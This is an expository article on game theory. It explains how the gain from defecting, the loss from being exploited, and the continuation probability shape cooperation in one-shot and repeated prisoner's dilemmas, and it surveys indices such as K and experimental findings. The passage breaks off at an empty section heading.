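# How the size of losses relative to gains affects cooperation in repeated social dilemmas

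## The prisoner's dilemma and how its gains and losses are measured

In a social dilemma, each person does better by looking after themselves, whatever the others do, but if everyone does so, all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest case, with two players who each choose to cooperate or defect, and it is probably the best-known game in the social sciences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of two prisoners in separate cells, each of whom goes free by confessing if the other stays silent. Researchers have used the game ever since to study when people cooperate. They vary payoffs such as how much a player gains by defecting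 on someone who cooperates and how much a player loses by cooperating with someone who defects.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives an everyday case. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each would rather have two caps than one, and any cap rather than none. Each must either keep their cap or give it to the other. Bill does best to keep his cap whatever Rose does, because he then owns two caps instead of one if she gives hers away, and one instead of none if she keeps it. Rose can reason in the same way, so both keep their caps and go on wearing the colour they like less.

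### Four payoffs and two conditions

Four letters stand for what a player can earn.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | R | S |
| **Player defects** | T | P |

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who both cooperate each receive R, the reward, and two who both defect each receive P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector receives T, the temptation payoff, and the cooperator receives S, the "sucker's payoff". These payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S. Each player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

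Many researchers also require that 2R > T + S, which makes mutual cooperation the outcome with the highest joint earnings. Without this condition, two players who meet repeatedly could earn at least as much by taking turns defecting while the other cooperates. *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) traces the condition to Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah's work of 1965. Not every experiment satisfies it. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) set T at 7 dollars, P at 2 and S at 1, and gave R the values 3, 4, 5 and 6 in different sessions. With R at 3, two cooperators earn 6 dollars in total, while a defector and a cooperator earn 8. With R at 4, both totals are 8, so the condition still fails.

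### From four payoffs to two numbers

Payoffs in dollars, points and pounds are hard to compare, so economists rescale them by subtracting P from each payoff and dividing the results by R − P. The experiment in *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), for example, used payoffs of T = 120, R = 75, P = 30 and S = 15. Subtracting 30 gives 90, 45, 0 and −15, and dividing these by 45 gives 2, 1, 0 and −1/3.

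The same two steps work for any prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection always comes out at 0 and mutual cooperation at 1. The temptation payoff becomes (T − P)/(R − P). Since T − P is the sum of T − R and R − P, this equals 1 + g, where

g = (T − R)/(R − P).

The lone cooperator's payoff becomes (S − P)/(R − P), or −ℓ, where

ℓ = (P − S)/(R − P).

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of the experiments, put every game into this form:

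| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1 | −ℓ |
| **Player defects** | 1 + g | 0 |

Here g is the gain from defecting on a cooperator and ℓ is the loss from cooperating with a defector. Both are measured in units of the benefit of mutual cooperation, which is how much more each player earns when both cooperate than when both defect. In the example, g is 1 and ℓ is 1/3. The unit cancels in the loss-to-gain ratio ℓ/g, so the ratio equals (P − S)/(T − R), which is 15/45, or one third, in the example.

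On this scale, R is 1, T is 1 + g and S is −ℓ, so the condition 2R > T + S becomes 2 > 1 + g − ℓ, or g − ℓ < 1. The gain can exceed the loss, but only by less than the benefit of mutual cooperation. In the example the difference is 2/3, so the condition holds. In the game with R at 3 dollars, g is 4 and ℓ is 1, so the difference is 3 and the condition fails.

Two numbers can describe the whole game only if people's choices stay the same when a constant is added to all four payoffs or all four are multiplied by the same positive number. In standard theory this holds for utilities, whose scale has no natural zero or unit. Experimenters, however, pay in money, and for a self-interested player the same holds for money if utility rises linearly with earnings, meaning that the player is risk neutral. A player who cares more about going from 15 to 30 dollars than from 105 to 120 is playing a different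 game from the one in the payoff table, and so is a player who cares what the partner earns. Gächter and colleagues therefore call their payoffs "material" and make no claim about how they relate to utility.

Dal Bó and Fréchette checked the assumption on pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects. They estimated how cooperation depends on g and ℓ, then added the constant and the multiplier used to rescale each original payoff table. Neither had a significant effect. This supports the assumption for the range of payoffs that experimenters usually choose. It is weaker evidence about games whose payoffs have been shifted from above zero to below it, because testing that shift requires an experiment designed for it.

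Other measures can rank the same games differently. Some psychologists and political scientists divide by the full range of payoffs, T − S, as in the K-index and the indices of fear and greed. The economist Friederike Mengel measures the risk of cooperating as (P − S)/P and the temptation to defect as (T − R)/T. Gächter and colleagues point out that Mengel's indices stay the same when all payoffs double but change when a constant, such as a fee for turning up, is added to every payoff. Adding 30 to every payoff in the example lowers Mengel's risk index from 1/2 to 1/4 but leaves g and ℓ unchanged.

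### Three different things called a larger loss

Suppose two shops have agreed not to cut their prices. Saying that their losses have grown could mean three things. A shop that keeps to the agreement may now lose more customers to a rival that breaks it, which lowers S. A price war may now do more damage to both shops, which lowers P. Or trade may be so bad that both shops run at a loss whatever they do, which shifts all four payoffs down.

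| Change | T, R, P, S | g | ℓ | ℓ/g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120, 75, 30, 15 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Lone cooperator earns 15 less | 120, 75, 30, 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Mutual defection pays 10 less | 120, 75, 20, 15 | 9/11 | 1/11 | 1/9 |
| Every payoff falls by 100 | 20, −25, −70, −85 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Lowering S raises ℓ and leaves g unchanged. Only a player who cooperates can receive S, so lowering it should discourage cooperation if it has any effect. Lowering P reduces ℓ, because mutual defection becomes nearly as bad as cooperating with a defector, and a player who cooperates with a defector now gives up only 5. It also reduces g, because the benefit of mutual cooperation grows. A worse result from mutual defection may well encourage cooperation, then, although in ordinary speech it also counts as a bigger loss. Shifting all the payoffs below zero changes neither g nor ℓ. If people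 still behave differently, the reason must be how they feel about giving up money they already hold, which g and ℓ do not measure. There is no reason to expect the three changes to have the same effect, and a finding about one does not carry over to the others.

The same arithmetic makes experiments harder to interpret. When Charness and colleagues raised R from 3 to 6 dollars, ℓ fell from 1 to 1/4 even though P and S did not change, and g fell from 4 to 1/4. Christoph Engel and Lilia Zhurakhovska varied P across 11 games and held the other payoffs fixed. Gächter and colleagues object that a higher P both raises the risk of cooperating and shrinks the benefit of mutual cooperation, so either change could explain a fall in cooperation. Varying T and S is the cleanest approach, because with R and P fixed, T affects only g and S affects only ℓ. T.K. Ahn and colleagues used this design in 2001,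 with high and low values of both T and S.

### Why the donation game cannot separate gain from loss

In one very common version of the dilemma the gain and the loss are always equal. In the donation game each player can pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, where b is larger than c. Two givers earn b − c each and two players who keep their money earn 0. A player who keeps while the other gives gets b, and the lone giver ends up with −c. So T − R is b − (b − c), which is c, and P − S is 0 − (−c), which is also c. Both get divided by R − P, which is b − c, and therefore

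g = ℓ = c/(b − c).

Here g and ℓ are equal because a player who stops giving saves the same cost, c, whether or not the partner gives. If c is 1 and b is 3, both g and ℓ are 1/2. Raising c to 2 raises both to 2.

Bill and Rose are also playing this game. If each values their own cap at V and the other's at kV, with k > 1, then keeping one's cap is worth V more than giving it away, whatever the other does, and g and ℓ both equal 1/(k − 1).

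The donation game is convenient because a single ratio, b/c, describes it. Stark (2010) calls it one specific configuration of the general game and notes that evolutionary biologists often take it as their standard model of cooperation. But raising c increases both the gain from defecting and the loss from cooperating alone, so if cooperation falls, data from donation games alone cannot show whether the larger gain, the larger loss, or both are responsible. Economists have also often chosen payoffs that make the gain, g, equal to the loss, ℓ. This is true of seven of the 32 combinations of payoffs and game length that Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled, and of the game in Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan's 1978 experiment, one of the first on indefinite repetition.

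### One meeting, a known number, an unknown number

The effect of g and ℓ depends on whether the players will meet again. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where the players choose only once, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player could do better by changing only their own. This is true however large or small the gain and the loss. If people cared only about their own earnings, changing the payoffs would therefore not affect their choices as long as the game remained a prisoner's dilemma.

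A finitely repeated game has a known last round. Players who understand the game will defect in that round, since nothing follows it. Their choices in the round before cannot affect what happens in the last one, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. People do not behave this way in long games, at least until the last few rounds. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) found that the payoffs significantly affect how often people cooperate at the start.

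In an indefinitely repeated game, a random draw after each round decides whether the same two players go on, so nobody knows which round will be the last. The chance that they go on is the continuation probability, δ. One complete game between the same pair is called a supergame, and its average length is 1/(1 − δ) rounds, or 2 rounds if δ is 0.5 and 4 if it is 0.75. Subjects seem to understand this. When Pedro Dal Bó asked them to guess these lengths in a 2005 experiment, their answers averaged 1.96 and 3.81 rounds. In most laboratory sessions, players gain experience by playing many supergames, changing partners in between.

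Theorists treat a random ending as equivalent to impatience, in which a player values each later round at δ times the one before. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, note that this equivalence holds for risk-neutral players. Risk aversion can make defection attractive at values of δ where a risk-neutral player would cooperate, but Duffy and colleagues calculate that in their game this would require implausibly strong risk aversion. At a δ of 0.67, a player would need a coefficient of relative risk aversion above 1.1, and a field study in Denmark put the average at 0.741.

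### Strategies, and why researchers count first rounds

A strategy for a repeated game is a full plan, with a move for every course that play might take. Three simple ones recur throughout the literature:

- **Always Defect**: defect in every round.
- **Grim**: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for the rest of the supergame.
- **Tit for tat**: cooperate in the first round, then copy the partner's previous move.

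Theorists usually require more than a Nash equilibrium in repeated games. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the strategies must be best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including points it never reaches if both players follow their strategies. This excludes threats that a player would not want to carry out. Two players who both follow Always Defect always meet the requirement. Two who both follow Grim meet it if δ is high enough relative to the gain. They would carry out Grim's punishment because once both expect permanent defection, neither can do better than defect.

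Tit for tat generally fails the test. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects once by accident, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they alternate between T and S from then on. If the other player forgives the accident instead, both get R in every later round. Tit for tat deters the first defection only if steady R is worth at least as much as the alternation, but retaliating is worthwhile only if the alternation is worth at least as much as steady R. Both conditions hold only if the two are worth the same.

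People use these strategies in practice. Dal Bó and Fréchette collected estimates from 17 treatments and found that the three together account for a majority of play in 15 of them, and for at least 70 per cent in 11. However, Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, let subjects build chance into their strategies and found that most did so, although over time they drifted towards the same three.

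Grim and tit for tat both open with cooperation and look identical as long as both players cooperate, while Always Defect opens with defection. First-round choices therefore help distinguish cooperative strategies from Always Defect, and many studies count only those choices. Dal Bó and Fréchette give two practical reasons for focusing on the first round in most of their analysis. Supergames with random endings differ in length, which makes averages over all rounds hard to compare. Later choices also depend on what the partner has already done in that supergame, whereas first-round choices do not.

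The drawback is that a player's opening move may not show how they play later. Duffy and colleagues had people play against a computer and told them that it would follow Grim. Many opened with cooperation and later defected, apparently betting that the round would be the last. Just over half of the university students in the main experiment also cooperated at least once after defecting, when the computer was certain to keep defecting and cooperating could only lose them money.

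## The view that fear, greed and shared benefit each move people

Selfish players who meet only once should defect however large the gain and the loss are, because defecting always earns more. Many social psychologists expect real people to respond to both. In the example of the two shops that have agreed not to cut their prices, one owner may be tempted by the customers a price cut would win from a rival who keeps to the agreement, and may also fear that the rival will cut first. The profit the shops make while neither cuts gives the owner a reason to cooperate. Someone who weighs all three will defect more readily as the gain or the loss grows, and less readily as the shared profit grows.

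Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016), in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, call these three amounts greed (T − R), fear (P − S) and the value of exchange (R − P). Dividing greed and fear by the value of exchange gives g and ℓ, respectively. They use these terms only for differences between payoffs. To test whether people defect because they feel greedy or afraid, researchers would also need to know what each player expects the partner to do.

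In *The Effects of Strategy and Reward Structure on the Development of Cooperation*, Keiffer and Deutsch had players write down in every round what they thought the other participant would choose. A player who defects while expecting cooperation is exploiting the partner, and one who defects while expecting defection is protecting themselves. In the rounds they analysed, the "other participant" was actually a fixed program. In five of the six games, players exploited most when the program always cooperated and least when it played tit for tat. Defensive defection was most common when the program always defected. However, each combination of game and program had only six players or groups, and the experiment did not vary the size of the gain or the loss.

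### Rapoport and Chammah's seven games

Early experiments found different levels of cooperation. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, attributed this to differences in how economists and psychologists ran their sessions. To measure the effect of payoffs, researchers had to keep the method fixed and change only the payoffs.

In experiments published in 1965, Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah compared seven payoff tables in games of hundreds of rounds. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Amnon Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reports that the share of cooperative choices ranged from 26.8 to 77.4 per cent across the tables. The lowest share, still more than a quarter, came from the table with T = 50, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −50. In that table, the benefit of mutual cooperation is only 2 points, while the gain and the loss are both 49, so g and ℓ are both 24.5.

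A difference of 50 percentage points shows that payoffs matter a great deal in long games. It does not show that fear and greed are the reason, because a purely selfish player may also cooperate with a partner who can retaliate for hundreds of rounds. The averages also don't show changes over time. Colman, Pulford and Krockow (2018) note in *Persistent Cooperation and Gender Differences in Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma Games* that, according to Rapoport and Chammah, cooperation recovers if the game goes on long enough. In Colman and colleagues' own 300-round games, cooperation did not decline until the last few rounds.

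According to Keiffer and Deutsch's summary, Rapoport, Chammah and Carol Orwant concluded in 1964 that cooperation rises with R and falls with T and P. The effect of P is consistent with g and ℓ, since a worse payoff for mutual defection lowers both. The summary omits S, the only payoff that changes the loss alone. The table with the least cooperation cannot isolate the effect of the loss either, because its gain and loss are equal.

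### The K-index

Rapoport wanted a single number, computed from the payoffs, that would predict which games produce more cooperation. His K-index, the subject of *A note on the "index of cooperation" for Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rapoport, 1967), is

K = (R − P)/(T − S).

The bottom of the fraction is the distance from the worst payoff to the best, which is the sum of T − R, R − P and P − S. Dividing top and bottom by R − P gives

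K = 1/(1 + g + ℓ).

K approaches 1 when the gain and the loss are both tiny, and 0 when either is very large. The indices of greed and fear use the same range:

greed = (T − R)/(T − S) = g/(1 + g + ℓ)

fear = (P − S)/(T − S) = ℓ/(1 + g + ℓ).

The three numerators add up to 1 + g + ℓ, which is their shared denominator, so K + greed + fear = 1. With payoffs of 120, 75, 30 and 15, K is 45/105, or 3/7, greed is also 3/7, and fear is 1/7.

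Because the three shares must add up to 1, a change in one payoff affects all of them. Raising T from 120 to 130 lowers the fear index from 0.14 to 0.13, even though a player who cooperates with a defector gives up as much as before. So when a study finds that cooperation falls as the greed index rises, at least one of the other two indices has also changed.

K depends only on the sum of g and ℓ, so a unit of loss counts as much as a unit of gain. In the example, either raising T by 15 or lowering S by 15 reduces K from 3/7 to 3/8. Keeping R at 75 and P at 30 but setting T at 90 and S at −15 swaps the values of g and ℓ, so that g is 1/3 and ℓ is 1. The loss-to-gain ratio rises from 1/3 to 3, but K stays at 3/7. If K predicts cooperation correctly, people should cooperate equally often in the two games.

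K can rank games by how much cooperation to expect, but it can't predict the rate of cooperation. In the game with the least cooperation, K is 2/100, yet 26.8 per cent of choices were cooperative. In 2001, T.K. Ahn and colleagues proposed a more flexible index, which starts from a constant and subtracts one multiple of greed and another of fear. If the two multiples are equal, the index ranks games as K does. Experiments that vary T and S separately can test whether they are equal.

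K also has a strategic justification that does not depend on players' feelings. Suppose the partner's next move matches the player's last one with probability m and is the opposite otherwise. Over a long game, someone who always cooperates averages mR + (1 − m)S, and someone who always defects averages mP + (1 − m)T. Cooperating gives the higher average if m(R − P) exceeds (1 − m)(T − S), that is, if m is above 1/(1 + K). With K at 3/7, the partner has to match more than 70 per cent of the time. *How to make cooperation the optimizing strategy in a two‐person game*, a paper on this kind of partial tit for tat, shows that the lowest matching rate that makes full cooperation the best reply changes steadily with K. The sum g + ℓ also appears in the theory of risk dominance, for a different reason.

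### How altruism turns payoffs into choices

K is one guess about how people combine the motives of fear, greed and shared benefit. In models of social preferences, the combination is instead derived from how players would act if they cared about their partner's earnings.

Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, uses the simplest form, in which a player's utility is their own payoff plus α times the partner's. A selfish player has an α of 0, and a player with an α of 0.5 values a dollar for the partner at 50 cents.

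Suppose the player is sure that the partner will cooperate. Cooperating gives up T − R and spares the partner a loss of R − S, so it is worthwhile if α is at least (T − R)/(R − S). If the partner is sure to defect, cooperating gives up P − S and hands the partner an extra T − P, so α must be at least (P − S)/(T − P). A player who thinks the partner will cooperate with probability q averages the two cases and cooperates if

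α ≥ [q(T − R) + (1 − q)(P − S)] / [q(R − S) + (1 − q)(T − P)].

The table gives the altruism a player needs in the running example, and after a change of 10 in either T or S.

| Chance that the partner cooperates | T = 120, S = 15 | T raised to 130 | S lowered to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

In the middle row, increasing the gain has the same effect as increasing the loss by the same amount. At q = 1/2 the required altruism is (1 − K)/(1 + K), so K is the right index for an altruist who thinks the partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, but not for one who is more optimistic or pessimistic.

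Raising T can make an altruist more willing to cooperate (top row). If the altruist cooperates and the partner defects, the partner receives T, so a larger T does the partner more good. A larger T also makes it more tempting to defect on a cooperator. If q is the chance that the partner cooperates, each extra dollar of T adds (1 − q)α to the value of cooperating and q to the value of defecting, so a higher T favours cooperation whenever (1 − q)α is greater than q. For a player with an α of 0.5, this means q must be below one third. Lowering S (bottom row) makes being exploited worse for the partner, so an altruist who is sure the partner will cooperate becomes less willing to defect.

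Hashidate finds the same reversal when the players know each other's altruism and choose at random, each cooperating just often enough to leave the other indifferent between cooperating and defecting. In the example, two players with an α of 0.2 cooperate 8 per cent of the time when T is 120 and 10 per cent when it is 130. If one player seldom cooperates, a higher T makes the other keener to cooperate, for the reason just given. The first must then cooperate more often to make the other indifferent again, because the gain exceeds the loss in this game, so a more cooperative partner makes defecting more attractive. With an α of 0.5, the same increase in T lowers cooperation from 67 to 58 per cent.

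So the reversal can occur only among players who are altruistic but expect little cooperation. Researchers could look for it in the data, but the early finding that cooperation falls with T is not evidence of it. Another of Hashidate's formulas, for known altruism when the loss exceeds the gain, implies that entirely selfish players cooperate. That formula must be wrong, because defection is dominant for them, but the rule for a player with a given belief does not depend on it.

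The cooperation rate is the share of players with at least the required altruism, so predicting it depends on how altruism varies across people. If players' beliefs are accurate, this share must equal q, the rate they expect, and more than one value may fit. Hashidate takes T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −2, so that the loss is twice the gain, and spreads altruism (α) evenly between 1/3 and 1. Practically nobody cooperates if everyone expects defection, because the required altruism is then 1, but everybody does if everyone expects cooperation, because it falls to 1/3. The all-defect outcome is unstable here because if players expected even 1 per cent to cooperate, about 1.5 per cent would want to, and cooperation would grow from there.

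If the gain and the loss are swapped, so that T is 3 and S is −1, K is still 1/4, but the same population has only one consistent cooperation rate, about 55 per cent. (The swapped game just fails the condition 2R > T + S, since both sides equal 2.) Two games with the same K can therefore differ in how much cooperation they produce and in whether players' expectations can push it up or down.

### Inequity aversion and reciprocity

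People may dislike unequal outcomes rather than simply wish the partner well. In Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt's model, which Hashidate also applies, a player loses utility by earning either less or more than the partner. The rate of loss is called envy when the player earns less and guilt when the player earns more. Envy and guilt affect utility only when one player cooperates and the other defects, because otherwise the two earn the same.

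Defecting on a cooperator then brings T − R in money and costs guilt × (T − S). Cooperating with a defector loses P − S in money and a further envy × (T − S). After dividing everything by T − S, the player cooperates if

q × (guilt − greed) ≥ (1 − q) × (envy + fear),

where greed and fear are the two indices defined above. Nobody chose the indices with this model in mind, but they are the form in which payoffs enter it. A player whose guilt rate is below the greed index never cooperates. With a guilt rate of 0.6 and an envy rate of 0.2, a player in the running example needs to think the partner at least 67 per cent likely to cooperate. If T rises to 130, the figure is 73 per cent.

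In this model, a higher T can only discourage cooperation, because the player envies a partner who earns T at the player's expense. An altruist would take some consolation in the partner's income. The two models' predictions about T therefore differ when the partner is likely to defect, and an experiment that raised T for players who expect defection could distinguish them.

Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, assume reciprocity without specifying the motive behind it. In their model, cooperating becomes more attractive as the partner becomes more likely to cooperate. Each player has a threshold and cooperates if the partner's chance of cooperating is above it. Some have a threshold below 0 and always cooperate, some have one above 1 and always defect, and the rest are conditional cooperators. In equilibrium, the share of players who cooperate equals the chance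 of cooperation that players expect.

Payoffs affect cooperation by changing players' thresholds, and expectations magnify the effect. If thresholds are spread evenly from −0.5 to 1.5, one of the cases Andreoni and Samuelson allow, half the players cooperate. If a larger loss then raises every threshold by 0.1, cooperation falls to 45 per cent as long as players still expect 50. Once they expect 45, more players stop cooperating, and cooperation settles at 40 per cent. Half of the fall comes directly from the payoffs and half from lower expectations of others' cooperation. The model does not determine whether a unit of loss raises thresholds by more than a unit of gain.

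If social preferences explain why payoffs matter, people who care more about others should respond differently to the same game. Moisan, Ten Brincke and colleagues (2018), in *Not all Prisoner’s Dilemma games are equal*, measured people's social preferences and had them play a collection of prisoner's dilemmas repeatedly. Kind players consistently did well in some games, but their partners could exploit them in others. Cooperation in some games did not depend on social preferences at all, which suggests that concern for the partner is only part of the explanation.

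### What a single index leaves out

Kitts and colleagues object to K because it makes greed and fear interchangeable. In several of the behavioural studies they review, greed reduced cooperation while fear had weaker or inconsistent effects, but others found that either can reduce it. Later experiments have directly compared games with equal K.

Their own objection would hold even if individuals gave greed and fear equal weight. They simulated a grid of agents who each play their eight neighbours and then copy whichever neighbour earned most. They varied greed and fear separately, with the value of exchange fixed, and found very different effects on how far cooperation spread. Part of the reason is that a cooperator surrounded by cooperators never receives S, while a defector on the edge of such a cluster collects T from several neighbours at once. This result applies to populations that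 imitate success and is not evidence about how one person weighs a loss.

In 2003, Brent Simpson tested whether men defect out of greed and women out of fear, using one game for each motive, and found support only for the greed hypothesis. *Nothing to Fear but Fear Itself* (2005) argues that his fear game contained no real risk of exploitation, because a player's partner had no reason to exploit them, however large the loss would be. Results from an asymmetric game, in which the two players faced different payoffs and the risk was real, supported the hypothesis that women defect out of fear. Players' expectations of their partners helped explain the difference between the sexes.

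The article concludes that K needs to be redefined. In a symmetric game, the partner's gain is the same as the player's own, so K already includes it. In an asymmetric game, an index computed from one player's payoffs omits the partner's temptation, even though that temptation is what makes the loss likely. Other proposals keep K and add to it. One treats cooperation as a gamble yielding R or S and defection as a gamble yielding T or P, and adds a second index for how risky cooperation is compared with defection. *The Uniform N-Person Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Goehring and Kahan, 1976) built and tested an index for games with more than two players.

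No formula in T, R, P and S can capture the effect of how a game is presented. Dean Pruitt showed this in 1965 with "decomposed" games, which list what each choice gives to oneself and to the other player. For example, a game with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0 can be presented as a choice between giving the other player 3 (cooperating) and giving oneself 1 (defecting). It can also be presented so that cooperating gives oneself 1 and the other player 2, while defecting gives oneself 2 and takes 1 from the other player. Both versions produce the same four payoffs when the two players' choices are added up. Yet Pruitt found more cooperation in two of his decomposed versions than in the ordinary table, and less in a third. A game can be decomposed this way only if the gain equals the loss, as in the donation game.

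Researchers have kept proposing new indices. In *A Taxonomy of Prisoner's Dilemma Indexes*, Stivers, Murphy and colleagues (2025) found that many are mathematically the same and sorted the rest into six families, which they link to prosociality, greed, fear and risk. In their meta-analysis of 280 results, no index they tested explained more than 7.57 per cent of the variation in cooperation. Indices of the incentive to cooperate were the most consistently strongly related to cooperation. Experiments differ in much besides their payoffs, so payoffs can still have large effects within a single experiment, such as the 50-point range that Rapoport and Chammah found. But the low figure does mean that a game's index is a poor guide to how much cooperation a new experiment will produce.

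## The view that only temptation and patience should matter

A shop owner may keep an agreement not to cut prices because the two shops will still be competing next month, and undercutting wins extra customers only until the rival cuts prices too. The owner need not care about the rival's income or feel any reluctance to cheat. In the standard theory of repeated games, selfish players cooperate only because the other player can respond in this way. Whether they can sustain cooperation depends on the gain, g, and the continuation probability, δ, which stands in for patience, but not on the loss, ℓ.

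The idea is almost as old as the game. According to *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012), John Nash set it out in private correspondence that Merrill Flood quoted in 1952. Nash noted that patient players can sustain cooperation, for instance by following Grim, if the rounds never end, but not if they know which round is the last.

### The lowest δ that sustains cooperation

Suppose the partner follows Grim. On the rescaled payoffs, mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. A player who cooperates throughout earns 1 in the first round, another 1 if there is a second round, which has probability δ, and so on. The expected total is

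1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

A player who defects in the first round earns 1 + g at once. The partner then defects for good, the player can do no better than defect as well, and every later round pays 0. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if

1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + g,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

The average number of rounds in a supergame is 1/(1 − δ), so cooperation can last only if that average is at least 1 + g.

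| Gain (g) | Lowest δ | Average rounds at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 3 |

Waiting before defecting does not change the comparison, because with a constant δ a player in round ten can expect as many further rounds as a player in round one. No other strategy could sustain steady cooperation at a lower δ, because none can punish a defector more harshly than Grim. A player can secure at least 0 per round by always defecting, and a defector gets exactly that against Grim.

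In the original payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). For the running example of 120, 75, 30 and 15, it is 45/90, or 0.5. Duffy and colleagues use this value to judge when their subjects should cooperate with the computer. Small changes in the payoffs can change the threshold a lot. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, set T at 50, P at 25 and S at 12, and varied R. The threshold is 0.72 when R is 32, 0.40 when R is 40, and 0.08 when R is 48.

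### Why the loss drops out

S does not appear in the formula. If S in the running example fell from 15 to −330, a player who cooperated with a defector would give up the equivalent of eight rounds of mutual cooperation, but the threshold would still be 0.5.

If both players follow Grim, neither ever receives S. A player deciding whether to defect compares R in every round with T once and P from then on. Defecting gives the partner S for one round, but a selfish player doesn't count that. S matters only after a defection, when a player who went back to cooperating would get S instead of P. Any S below P is enough to discourage this, so the size of the loss makes no difference.

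Economists have carried this omission into their models of real agreements. *Prisoners' Other Dilemma* (Spagnolo and Blonski, 2003) points out that the usual models of collusion leave out what a party earns when others cheat. So do the usual models of relational contracts, agreements that hold because the parties value the continuing relationship.

### From a possibility to a prediction

The argument for ignoring the loss starts from the fact that, in equilibrium, each player's expectation of the other is correct. If two shop owners both see that the agreement pays, and each knows that the other sees it, neither has reason to expect cheating, however much being cheated would cost. An owner who is afraid anyway has misjudged the rival, and experience should correct the mistake. Both owners also earn more from the agreement than from a price war, so if they can settle on any equilibrium, they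 have every reason to settle on a cooperative one.

Researchers on collusion commonly assume that firms coordinate on a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, meaning that no other equilibrium would give one firm more without giving another less. The economist Jean Tirole called this assumption a natural method in a 1988 textbook, which Dal Bó and Fréchette quote in their survey. In a symmetric dilemma, the obvious candidate is mutual cooperation in every round. The theory then predicts that everybody cooperates above the threshold and nobody cooperates below it.

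Others use the threshold to measure how stable a cartel is. *The critical discount factor as a measure for cartel stability?* (Bruttel, 2009) cites a study of the merger of two French mineral water suppliers in the Nestlé–Perrier case that treated a higher threshold as a sign of less stable collusion. This makes sense if nobody knows how patient the firms are, because a higher threshold leaves fewer values of δ at which collusion can last. But if δ is known, the theory determines only whether collusion can last, so it should not matter how far δ lies above the threshold.

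Bruttel tested this with pairs of subjects who set prices in a laboratory market. She compared two versions with different thresholds, both below the actual δ. Subjects departed from collusion significantly more often in the version with the higher threshold. The threshold may therefore help predict which agreements are fragile, even though people do not treat it as a strict cutoff.

### The folk theorem

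Mutual cooperation in every round is one equilibrium among many. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them more, on average, than they could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can secure P by always defecting. The players can sustain a pattern that gives both of them more than P by answering any departure from it with permanent defection, because neither will then give up the rest of the pattern for a gain in one round.

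The schedule need not be fair or efficient. In the running example, one player could defect in every third round while the other always cooperates, so the first would average 90 per round and the second 55. The second player's average is below the 75 from steady cooperation but well above the 30 from mutual defection. At a δ of 0.9, neither gains by departing from the schedule. The players could also cooperate in even rounds and defect in odd ones, or never cooperate at all.

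The loss does matter to some of these arrangements. *Cooperation under the shadow of the future* (Dal Bó, 2002) includes a game with payoffs of T = 100, R = 65, P = 35 and S = 10. Steady cooperation requires a δ of at least 35/65, or 0.54, so the players cannot sustain it at 0.5, but they can take turns defecting. The player whose turn it is to cooperate gives up P − S, or 25, for a chance of earning T − P, or 65, more than mutual defection pays in the next round. This is worthwhile if δ is at least 25/65, or 0.38, and a larger loss would raise that threshold. The claim that ℓ is irrelevant therefore applies to equilibria in which both players cooperate in every round.

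The theory is hard to refute because it allows so many equilibria, an abundance Tirole called "an embarrassment of riches". *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) shows that subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out virtually no behaviour over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game.

Researchers can thus use the threshold to predict when steady cooperation is possible, but not how often it will happen. In their survey, Dal Bó and Fréchette draw a weaker prediction from it, that people should cooperate at least as much when mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium as when it cannot. Modern experiments support this prediction, although only about half of experienced players cooperate in the first round of games above the threshold.

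### The experiments of 1978 and 1983

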